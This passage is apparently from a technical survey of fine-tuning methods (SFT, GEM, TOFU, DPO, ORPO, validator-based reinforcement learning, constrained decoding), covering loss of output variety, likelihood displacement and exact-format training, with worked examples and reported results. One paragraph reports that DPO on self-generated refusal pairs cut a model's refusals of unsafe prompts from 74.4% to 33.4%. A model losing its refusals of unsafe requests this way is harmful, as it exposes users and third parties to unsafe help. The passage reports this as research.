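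Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, make the stronger claim that the reverse KL is a primary cause of collapse in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Besides changing the divergence, their method sorts the training prompts by whether the starting model can already solve them, then applies only the reward to hard prompts and only the divergence term to easy ones. The divergence term is computed on the starting model's own correct answers. With forward KL, it amounts to SFT on those answers, so the method mixes reinforcement learning with rehearsal of problems the model could already solve.

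In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write SQL database queries. On the benchmark that matched the training data, the chance of at least one correct query in 16 attempts was 75.0% before training, 71.8% after training with a reverse-KL penalty and 71.6% with the forward-KL method. The near-equal results after training suggest that reverse KL does not inherently destroy variety. The two methods did differ on mathematics, which the training did not include. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks, again with several attempts per problem, was 60.4 before training, 48.5 with reverse KL and 61.0 with forward KL.

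That is a large effect, but the formulas for the optimum do not explain it. They describe the ideal output for each prompt that the objective covers, and SQL training covers no mathematics problems. Performance on those problems depends on how changes spread through the model's shared parameters, and rehearsing old answers may well help there regardless of what the theory of divergences predicts. The amount of rehearsal also mattered. When Li and colleagues applied their Jensen–Shannon variant to all the training prompts, the 16-attempt score on the matching benchmark rose to 76.6%, above the starting model, while the accuracy of the single most likely answer fell from 62.8% to 57.4%.

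Both groups can therefore be right about much of what they measured, but they disagree about the cause and about whether changing the divergence is enough. Li and colleagues hold that the reverse KL drives a model towards a single solution. The formula for its optimum contradicts this when several solutions earn equal rewards, because those solutions keep the relative proportions they had under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues predict that a forward-KL penalty will not preserve variety when β is very small. In their number task, ordinary training with that penalty did give less varied answers than training with their modified rewards, at similar accuracy. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) still attribute the problem to the reverse KL, but they train the model to match an explicit target distribution, which is close to what GX-Chen and colleagues recommend.

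## Training dynamics: what each update does to the probability of an output

Training approaches its optimum in a limited number of small steps, and each step changes the probability of many outputs besides those it trains on. These side effects can make a preferred output less likely, and they cause much of the loss of variety during fine-tuning.

### The supervised update

A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token, then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to get probabilities. If training could adjust the logits directly, one SFT step would change the logit of token $j$ by

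$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[j = y^*] - p_j\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $p_j$ is the token's current probability, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[j = y^*]$ is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for the others. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works through a case with four tokens at probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third is the demonstrated token. Its logit rises by $0.8\eta$, and the others fall by $0.4\eta$, $0.3\eta$ and $0.1\eta$. With $\eta = 1$, far larger than in practice, the probabilities become 0.26, 0.22, 0.43 and 0.09.

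A supervised fine-tuning update lowers the logit of each alternative token in proportion to its current probability, so the logits of the most plausible alternatives fall the most. If the demonstration reads "I like coffee", the update lowers the logit of "tea", a likely continuation, much more than that of an absurd word.

This is compatible with the earlier result that SFT copies the demonstrators' proportions. If 60% of demonstrators write "March" in the story opening and 40% write "April", the updates cancel out when the model assigns those same probabilities. But a fine-tuning dataset often has only one demonstration per prompt. If it uses "March", no other demonstration for that prompt raises the probability of "April", and the update reaches zero only when "March" has a probability of 1. Any remaining variety has to come from similar prompts with different demonstrations, or from pretraining.

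Because all outputs depend on the same parameters, an update also changes the probability of text that is not in the training example. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, measured this by training small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 examples and checking the probability of other responses every 25 updates. The probability of paraphrases of the demonstration rose for a while and then fell. So did that of the rejected response from the same preference pair, which SFT never used. The probability of random strings of English words fell throughout. Ren and Sutherland's explanation is that making the demonstration more probable pushes similar outputs up, but also pushes every output except the demonstration down. The upward push weakens as the model learns the demonstration.

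The probability of one kind of response, the demonstration for a different question in the training set, kept rising. This may partly explain why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with material that belongs to another.

### Ignoring rare patterns and forgetting old ones

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) divides the loss of variety into two parts. *Ignorance* is the failure to learn patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data, such as opening a story with dialogue. *Forgetting* is the loss of patterns that the base model had learned but that are absent from the fine-tuning data, such as opening a story with a letter or a police report.

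One study fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with responses, and sampled ten outputs per prompt. Self-BLEU measured the overlap in words and phrases between outputs to the same prompt on a scale from 0 to 100, where a lower score means more variety. Supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral-12B's score from 11.4 to 22.5 on short-story completion and from 12.7 to 44.5 on short general questions. Scores rose on both tasks for five of the six models. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on stories, and its makers had already post-trained it.

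Some of the base models' variety was incoherence. A judge model gave Mistral's stories 3.9 out of 5 before SFT and 4.8 after. Klypa and Cherednichenko also tested an existing loss called λ-PR, which increased variety, lowering Self-BLEU to 3.7, but reduced quality to 2.5. A useful remedy has to recover variety while keeping the coherence that SFT adds.

### Changing the supervised loss

Li and colleagues object that the ordinary update lowers the logit of every alternative token, including sensible ones, and has no natural stopping point. They propose GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation) instead. In its simplest form, GEM compares the demonstrated token with the model's most probable token. If they differ, it lowers the most probable token's logit and raises the demonstrated token's by the same amount. If they match, it does nothing, because always choosing the most probable token would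 already produce the demonstrated text.

The version for real networks softens this rule. At each position it does the following:

1. It computes the model's probabilities $p_j$.
2. It sharpens them by raising each to the power $1/T$, with $T$ between 0 and 1, and rescaling so that they sum to one. Likely tokens get a larger share and rare ones a smaller share.
3. It updates the logits as SFT does, but with the sharpened values $s_j$ in place of $p_j$:

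$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[j = y^*] - s_j\big)$$

At $T = 1$ this is ordinary SFT, and as $T$ approaches 0 it becomes the simple rule. Suppose the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.8 and two rivals have 0.1 each. Ordinary SFT still raises the demonstrated token's logit by 0.2 and lowers each rival's by 0.1. With $T = 0.7$, the value Li and colleagues used, GEM raises the demonstrated token's logit by 0.09 and lowers each rival's by 0.05.

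When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the UltraFeedback dataset, its output entropy was 0.42 with SFT and 0.76 with GEM. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, pass@100 was 75.5% with SFT and 82.5% with GEM, while direct performance was almost the same (32.7 and 32.6). The average score on six general benchmarks fell from the pretrained model's by 1.5 points with SFT and 0.3 with GEM.

Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM's gradient is the same as that of ordinary SFT applied to the sharpened probabilities. With unlimited training, a GEM model sampled at a temperature of 1 would therefore match an SFT model sampled at $1/T$, or about 1.43, so one could get the same variety by raising the SFT model's temperature. Either method would also flatten the data's proportions, turning a 3% rate of quoted order numbers in the ticket demonstrations into 8%. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that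 real fine-tuning stops well short of this point, so the two losses produce different models. Li and colleagues' results partly support this, since GEM left the parameters closer to their pretrained values, which a change of sampling temperature cannot do.

GEM is aimed at forgetting. For ignorance, Klypa and Cherednichenko turned to focal loss, an older method from computer vision that gives less weight to examples the model already handles well. It multiplies the ordinary SFT update by

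$$g(p) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1} \log p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the demonstrated token. With γ = 3, this factor is about 0.004 at $p = 0.9$, 0.38 at $p = 0.5$ and 1.3 at $p = 0.1$. It then falls slightly for even rarer tokens, some of which are probably errors in the data.

Their own loss, Tempered Focal (TOFU), multiplies the GEM update by this factor. The factor uses the original probabilities because sharpened ones would make rare tokens look even rarer and exaggerate their weight. Suppose there are two possible tokens at a position, with γ = 3 and $T = 0.8$. If the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.1, TOFU raises its logit by about 1.2, compared with 0.9 for SFT. If the probability is 0.9, TOFU raises the logit by about 0.0002, compared with 0.1 for SFT. Training therefore almost stops on tokens the model mostly gets right. This could be a problem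 for a strict format, because a model that gives each of thirty required tokens a probability of 0.9 gets them all right only 4% of the time.

The results for Mistral-12B show what each change contributes:

| Training | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality | Questions: Self-BLEU | Questions: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
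| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |

TOFU had less overlap than GEM on both tasks for all six models. In mathematics, models trained with TOFU mostly solved a wider range of problems, but less reliably. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solved 88.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts after TOFU and 81.7% after SFT, but its average success rate was 46.8% after TOFU and 60.1% after SFT. The sampling temperature in the mathematics comparison also differed: it was 0.3 for TOFU and 1.0 for SFT.

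It is less clear that ignorance and forgetting cause the overlap. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that focal loss helps because it counters ignorance, and GEM because it counters forgetting. But both losses also make a model less confident in general, which would lower the overlap whatever its cause. A more direct test would count how often the outputs contain rare patterns from the fine-tuning data and patterns found only in the pretraining data.

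### The preference update

A DPO step has two parts, an SFT-like push up on the chosen output and an equally weighted push down on the rejected one. Write $m$ for the margin, which is β times the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. The step then follows

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

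The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start of training, when the model equals the reference, and shrinks as the chosen output becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. When the margin $m$ is 3, the weight is below 0.05, so pairs that the model already separates well hardly change the model.

As with IPO, the loss depends only on how much the gap between the two log-probabilities has grown since the start. Suppose β is 0.1 and training changes one pair as follows:

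| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen output | −20 | −24 |
| Log-probability of rejected output | −21 | −35 |
| Gap | 1 | 11 |
| Margin (0.1 × growth in gap) | 0 | 1 |
| Weight on the pair | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The loss has more than halved, yet the chosen output is now about 55 times less likely, since $e^4 \approx 55$. The loss would be the same, 0.31, if training had instead moved the chosen output to −15 and the rejected one to −26, even though the chosen output would then be 148 times more likely.

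### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall of this kind likelihood displacement. Several groups had already reported it, including Pal and colleagues, who proposed the variant DPO-Positive in response. The usual explanations were long outputs, many interacting examples or a model that was too small. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement.

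The chosen token still lost probability in every run, by at least 0.21. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

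The cause lies in how a model computes logits. It represents the text so far as a vector, and each token has a vector of its own. A token's logit is the dot product of the two. A DPO step on one-token answers moves the text vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Consider a made-up case with two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit |
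|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Never (rejected) | (−1.5, 1) | −1.75 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.5 |

Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0.5, −1). "Never" is the stronger denial, so an update away from it is also an update towards agreement. The update makes "No" more probable relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also makes "Yes" more probable relative to both. The more the chosen and rejected answers have in common, the more of the chosen answer's own direction cancels in the subtraction.

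For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). To calculate it, they sum the model's text vectors over all positions in the chosen output and do the same for the rejected output. They then take the dot product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the chosen output's sum. They divided two public preference datasets by this score and trained separately on subsets of 512 pairs. The probability of the chosen outputs fell more in subsets with higher scores, but rose in those with the lowest scores.

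Pal and colleagues had pointed to a simpler warning sign, pairs of outputs that differ by only a few edits. The ticket example shows why this is plausible. Its two outputs are identical up to the quotation mark before 4471, so the push up and the push down cancel exactly over that stretch. After it, training pushes the same field names and punctuation up in one context and down in an almost identical one, and the net effect could raise or lower their probability. In the tests of Razin and colleagues, however, edit distance did not predict which subsets showed displacement. Those tests used general chat data, so they leave open whether near-copies cause displacement in a dataset made up mostly of them.

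### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland tracked many kinds of response during DPO and found that all of them became less likely, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected outputs. They attribute this to a "squeezing effect". Pushing down one token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its probability, so nearly all of the increase goes to the token that was already most likely. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and a step of size 1 pushes down only the last. The probabilities become 0.957, 0.028, 0.013 and 0.002. The second token loses more than half its probability, even though the step targeted only the fourth.

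In DPO, the push up on the chosen output offsets the push down on the rejected output where the two share a context. Once they diverge, the rejected output's tokens are pushed down without a matching push up, and shared parameters carry the effect to similar contexts. The effect is strongest when the rejected output was already unlikely, which is common when another model or a person wrote it. To find where the lost probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen output. The log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 during eight passes of DPO. A model that concentrates this much probability on its most likely tokens may start repeating phrases.

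The DPO loss gives little weight to pairs with a large margin, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, finds that this often does not limit the damage enough. When the rejected output is plainly bad (an "easy negative"), the loss is small, but the push to lower that output's probability can still be large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) links the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and proposes a training method that favours flatter regions.

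The probability of the chosen output need not fall, although *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that it must. Averaged over the reference model's own outputs, the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference's equals minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. If the reference has been through SFT on the chosen outputs, they may resemble its own samples closely enough for this average to apply to them, which would fit Ren and Sutherland's finding that longer SFT beforehand makes the fall worse. But the argument only concerns an average over typical samples, and the low-scoring subsets of Razin and colleagues are a direct counterexample to the claim that the probability must fall.

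Sampling the pairs from the model itself does not always prevent the problem either. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as preferable, and trained the model with DPO. The share of training prompts that it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals and a reward model chose the preferred one. Most of the training therefore lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and some of the lost probability went to compliant answers.

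A model's limited flexibility can have a similar result. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy model with three responses worth 1, 2 and 0, and a single parameter that raises the probability of the first response whenever it lowers that of the second. All the labels were correct, but the result depended on how often each pair was compared. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the second response, the best one, a probability of 0.48. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and 5 of each other pair, it gave that response 0.21, the lowest of the three.

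### Adding an imitation term

A common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen output to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$$

In the worked example, the fall in the chosen output's log-probability from −20 to −24 raises the SFT loss from 20 to 24. With λ = 0.1, the total loss rises from 2.69 to 2.71, so the drift no longer reduces it. DPO-Positive instead subtracts a penalty from the margin, and only when the chosen output's probability falls below its value under the reference model.

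ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, goes further and drops the reference model. It trains on the SFT loss plus a preference term based on odds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the output's token probabilities, which keeps long outputs from having vanishingly small odds. The SFT term teaches the task and keeps the chosen output's probability up, while the odds term raises the odds of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. ORPO can therefore combine SFT and preference optimisation in one stage.

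ORPO has not done especially well as a second stage. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ten methods on the same preference data. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of chat prompts, the length-adjusted win rate was 13.5% before training, 17.3% after ORPO and 25.1% after DPO. The starting model was already instruction-trained, so these results are little evidence of how well ORPO would replace SFT.

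Adding an imitation term also brings back the disadvantages of imitation, including the assumption that the chosen output is worth copying. In the Olmo 3 experiment, further SFT on the chosen outputs lowered the model's scores, so keeping their probability from falling may be the wrong aim for such data.

Two other remedies change the data. For the refusal task, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, measured by a length-adjusted version of their score. An SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised refusals further. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected outputs before DPO, so that the rejected outputs would no longer be improbable when DPO lowered their probability. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, but after four passes of DPO it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and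 60% of those judged by Claude.

### Wrong rankings that training leaves in place

Training can raise the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one and still leave the chosen output less likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen output the higher probability. Well-known models tuned with RLHF or DPO, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one of these datasets, four such models scored 40–42%, although perfectly optimising the objective would typically have given 93–99%. Length explains part of the shortfall, because chosen outputs tend to be longer, which makes them less probable. When adjusted for length, the four models' scores were 53–54%.

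DPO rarely corrected a wrong ranking. In training Pythia 2.8B, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. The loss improved mostly because DPO widened the gap in pairs that were already in the right order.

The weight on each pair helps explain this. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model favours the rejected output by 10 in log-probability. The pair starts with a weight of 0.5, but by the time the two outputs are equally probable, the weight is 0.27 and the loss is 0.31. If the reference model favours the rejected output by 50, the weight and the loss are both below 0.01 at that point, so the pair contributes very little to the update just when its ranking is about to change.

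These results date from 2024 and concern models of at most 7 billion parameters. Later work has supported the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues prove that even the ideal RLHF model ranks a pair wrongly if the rejected output's lead in log-probability under the reference model exceeds the reward difference divided by β. With a reward difference of 1 and β at 0.1, ideal training shifts the log-odds by 10 towards the chosen output, so a rejected output that starts 15 ahead ends 5 ahead. Their conclusion that DPO and RLHF then optimise different objectives seems too strong, because the two methods still share an optimum, even though that optimum doesn't rank every chosen output first.

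Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation, requires a larger margin before the weight on a pair fades. It scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, against 28.9% for DPO, with uncertainty of about two points on each. A higher win rate does not necessarily mean better rankings. *FocalPO* (2025) takes the opposite approach and concentrates training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

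Correcting every ranking might not help. In the 2024 experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to the reference. As training moved it further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving.

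## Experiments on exact formats and schemas

Developers often hear that SFT is for fixed formats and DPO is for matters of taste. OpenAI's guide for fine-tuning customers, *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), lists "generating content in a specific format" among the uses of SFT and advises against SFT for tasks where quality is subjective. It recommends DPO for tone and politeness, but not for teaching completely new tasks. Its worked example trains a customer-service assistant to sound cheerful. The guide also suggests running SFT on some of the preferred answers before DPO, and OpenAI's current documentation repeats this advice. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and will accept new training jobs only until 6 January 2027.

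SFT should do well on formats. In the ticket example, every bracket, quotation mark and field name is a target token, and nearly all of these tokens are the same in every correct demonstration. The SFT loss therefore keeps falling until the model gives each one a probability close to 1. The probabilities need to be that high because errors accumulate. At 0.99 per token, an output with 30 required tokens is right only 74% of the time. The DPO loss, by contrast, can fall while the required tokens become less likely.

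But the general weaknesses of imitation apply here too. The loss gives a closing brace no special weight, even though the output is useless without it, and the model is never trained on its own outputs. Experiments are needed to determine which of these considerations matters more.

### Direct comparisons of SFT and DPO

*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the result most favourable to OpenAI's advice. The task required each output to contain both an agentic trait, such as ambition, and a communal one, such as warmth. The SFT model met this requirement 99.87% of the time and the DPO model 4.51%. About 66% of the DPO model's outputs contained neither kind of trait. The paper concludes that pairwise methods in general, including RLHF, are poor at discrete logical requirements, because a preference pair can show that one output is better than another but not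 that a condition is mandatory.

That conclusion is too broad. If outputs with both traits win every comparison, the optimum derived earlier gives almost all the probability to such outputs when β is small. The objective can represent the rule, so the failure must have arisen in training. Probability may have moved to outputs that the pairs did not cover, which the DPO loss does not control. The experiment still shows that DPO can badly miss a requirement that SFT meets almost perfectly.

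Tool calling gives a more practical test. To use a tool, a model writes the tool's name and arguments in a format that a program can read. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, started with expert demonstrations of tool calls. After an SFT stage, they made preference pairs with the expert's call as chosen and a wrong call sampled from the model as rejected. They also kept an SFT term in the loss. On StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, Qwen3.5-2B scored as follows:

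| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 45.2% |
| SFT | 57.1% |
| SFT on the same demonstrations, rewritten in several call formats | 83.4% |
| Full method (rewritten demonstrations, SFT, then DPO with an SFT term) | 90.9% |
| Full method without the rewriting | 88.0% |
| Full method without the SFT term during DPO | 72.5% |
| Full method without the initial SFT stage | 0.0% |

The score of zero means the parser rejected every output. This is strange because the untrained model scored 45.2%, so preference training apparently destroyed a format the model could already produce some of the time. The result is consistent with OpenAI's advice to put SFT first. The size of DPO's contribution is hard to determine from the other rows, because rewriting the demonstrations gave SFT most of the gain by itself, and so did adding DPO without any rewriting. Comparing only plain SFT with the full method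 would hide this overlap.

Chen and Yuille also discarded any sampled call that the parser could not read. Because both calls in every pair were readable, DPO trained the model on which tool or argument to choose, not on how to write a readable call.

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, did use pairs of valid and broken outputs. They also came closest to comparing all the main approaches on one task, which was to write a recipe as JSON with ingredients, steps and nutritional information. The model was Qwen3-4B, and the results are averages over three runs:

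| Method | Correct structure | Parses as JSON | Invented field names | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 65.4% | 72.1% | 14.1% | 80.0% |
| DPO | 82.5% | 88.4% | 6.5% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 89.7% | 92.1% | 1.5% | 84.5% |
| Constrained decoding | 99.8% | 100.0% | 2.1% | 79.5% |

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the schema, and does so during generation rather than training. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several outputs per prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

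DPO beat SFT by 17 points on the kind of task that OpenAI assigns to SFT, but the comparison gave DPO extra information. To build the preference pairs, Hu and Wu sampled several outputs from the SFT model, then picked a valid one as chosen and one with a syntax error or missing field as rejected. DPO therefore learned from the model's own mistakes, using a program's labels of which outputs were valid, while SFT had no such labels. A fairer test would also run more SFT on the valid outputs, to separate the benefit of filtering from the benefit of contrasting valid outputs with invalid ones.

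The SFT baseline looks weak as well. Its outputs parsed less often than those of GPT-3.5 (82.1%) and Mistral-7B (83.5%), neither of which was trained on the task. The main comparison uses a single recipe dataset and about 500 training samples. Hu and Wu also report results for a PPO baseline, yet list the lack of one as a limitation. The experiment shows that DPO can repair formatting when the preference pairs contain formatting errors, but the 17-point gap is weak evidence about how the two methods compare in general.

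### Training against a schema validator

Both DPO and SFT need a person or model to produce a valid output first, which is a problem when the schema is complicated. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) built SchemaBench from about 40,000 real schemas collected from public sources. The average schema is more than 35,000 characters long and nests its definitions about 17 levels deep. The benchmark's three kinds of schema task require the model to fill in a complex schema, follow formatting rules written in plain language (for example, for a phone number or a strong password), or insert a string of special characters without breaking the JSON.

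Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a validator, in these steps:

1. The model writes several outputs for one schema.
2. The validator scores each output by the share of its tokens that are correct. An output that breaks halfway through still gets credit for its valid part.
3. A separate reward model, updated during training, adds a second score.
4. PPO raises the probability of outputs that score above the average of the others.

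Partial credit matters because a pass-or-fail reward would give a struggling model the same zero for almost everything it wrote. For Llama-3.1 8B, the results were:

| Test | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema tasks, average | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
| Complex schemas | 64.3% | 74.6% | 90.5% |
| Formatting rules in plain language | 33.1% | 46.6% | 78.7% |
| Special characters | 12.0% | 60.6% | 69.9% |
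| MATH-500 (mathematics problems), answered in JSON | 85.6% | 63.8% | 88.0% |

A validator's score is a verifiable reward rather than a preference, so these results are not evidence for DPO or for RLHF trained on human preferences. The method also used an additional reward model, so the validator may not account for all of the improvement.

The comparison with SFT is uneven because Lu and colleagues could not produce enough valid demonstrations for the complex schemas, a problem developers are likely to share. They tried automatic JSON generators and prompting other models. They also added about 62,000 examples from existing chat, reasoning and tool-calling datasets to the SFT data. Reinforcement learning needed only the schemas. This is a real advantage, but a developer with plenty of good demonstrations might see a smaller gap between the two methods.

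The reinforcement learning pipeline also taught the model to write comments about the structure alongside the fields, and the validator ignored these comments. In a short test on the smaller Llama-3.2 3B, a pass-or-fail reward raised the schema score from 28.5% to 31.2%. Adding the comments brought it to 44.9%, while adding partial credit brought it to 35.6%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reasoning before answering.

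The MATH-500 scores suggest that SFT on formats made the 8B model worse at mathematics and that reinforcement learning did not. However, the scoring was probably faulty, because GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored only 41.4% on the same test, less than half the 8B model's score before training. The 3B model improved with both methods, from 35.4% to 44.4% with SFT and to 43.2% with reinforcement learning.

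On a benchmark of live tool calls, reinforcement learning beat SFT for the 8B model (70.1% against 52.7%), but SFT won for the 3B model (64.1% against 57.0%). The validator's advantage is much clearer on the schema tasks themselves, where reinforcement learning won by at least 16 points at both sizes.

A model trained this way improves on what its reward measures. Hu and Wu's checker gave separate rewards for parsing as JSON and for including the required fields. When they removed the reward for required fields, 90.5% of outputs still parsed but only 45.6% had the correct structure. Removing the reward for parsing cut the share that parsed from 92.1% to 68.3%.

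### Enforcing the schema during generation

Constrained decoding does not change the model's parameters. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. After `"order_id":` in the ticket example, the schema requires an integer, so the program blocks a quotation mark. If the model assigned probabilities of 0.90 to the quotation mark, 0.08 to the digit 4 and 0.02 to the digit 1, rescaling would raise the 4 to 0.8 and the 1 to 0.2. The output would have the right type, but one time in five it would start with the wrong digit.

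This example shows how forcing a format can harm the content. The program picks among continuations to which the model assigned low probability, and the model then has to continue from there. If the model had already assigned a high probability to an integer, forcing the format would do almost no harm to the content.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, measured a large cost on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and required a JSON object with a reasoning field and an answer field:

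| Model | Correct answers in free text | Correct and valid with constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 76.9% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 80.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 85.1% | 32.8% |

More than half of Gemma's constrained outputs were exact duplicates. Constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as ordinary generation across the models and settings.

These figures probably overstate how much constrained decoding usually reduces accuracy. The prompts in the constrained runs did not ask for JSON or describe the format, so the program had to force the models to produce it. Galeone and colleagues also work for Alomana, the company whose prompt optimiser the paper proposes as an alternative. In Hu and Wu's recipe experiment, constrained decoding had about the same content accuracy as SFT (79.5% against 80.0%), but it was again slow, running at about a sixth of the normal speed.

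In the same paper, Gemma and GPT-4o responded to a simple prompt asking for JSON by wrapping every answer in a code fence, the marks that set off a block of code in a chat window. The parser could not read any of these outputs, although 88.4% of Gemma's answers and 95.7% of GPT-4o's were correct. A line of code that strips the fence would fix this without any training. With prompts from the company's optimiser, 84–87% of the three smaller models' outputs were valid and correct. Hu and Wu, by contrast, rewarded their model for including the fence.

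### Restricting DPO to the tokens that matter

If DPO spreads its effect over a whole output, one remedy is to limit the loss to the part where the two outputs differ in a way that matters. The Ling Team at Ant Group (2025) did this for formatting in *Every FLOP Counts*. Its Ling models still handled formatting instructions poorly after SFT and ordinary DPO, so the team added another DPO phase on pairs with identical reasoning but different formats, and masked everything except the formatting.

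In the notation used earlier, the mask changes the log-ratio of each output to

$$h^{\text{mask}}_\theta(y) = \sum_t m_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for formatting tokens and 0 for all others. The DPO loss is otherwise the same. In the ticket pair, the mask would keep the quotation marks around 4471 and drop the rest.

The mask stops DPO from lowering the probability of sound reasoning in the rejected output merely because the formatting was wrong. It is needed even for text that is the same in both outputs, because DPO's increase for the chosen output and its decrease for the rejected one cancel exactly only until the outputs diverge.

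The extra formatting phase raised scores on all seven benchmarks the Ling Team reports, each of which has specific formatting requirements. Scores rose by 6.6 points on questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam (57.1% to 63.7%), but by only 0.5 on the MATH benchmark (80.2% to 80.6%). On two other mathematics benchmarks, ordinary DPO had lowered the score slightly, and the formatting phase raised it above the SFT level. So DPO can correct formatting in a model that already has the necessary skills. The Ling Team gives no results for SFT on the same chosen outputs or for the same pairs without the mask, so it is unclear how much the contrast or the mask contributed.

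*Davinci-Tool* (2026) applies a similar restriction to tool use. After SFT, its 30-billion-parameter model trained on 1,150 pairs of attempts, with both attempts in a pair starting from the same situation and diverging at one decision. Later events in each attempt determined which decision was better, but the loss was computed only on the diverging turns.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, instead compared whole attempts at financial questions, each with several tool calls. They masked the data that the tools returned and trained on everything the model wrote. For each pair, the chosen attempt was a reference solution and the rejected one came from the SFT model. The results depended on the size of the model:

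| Measure | 8B, SFT | 8B, SFT then DPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool selection (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Attempts without a final answer | 10.2% | 16.3% | 43.9% | 5.8% |
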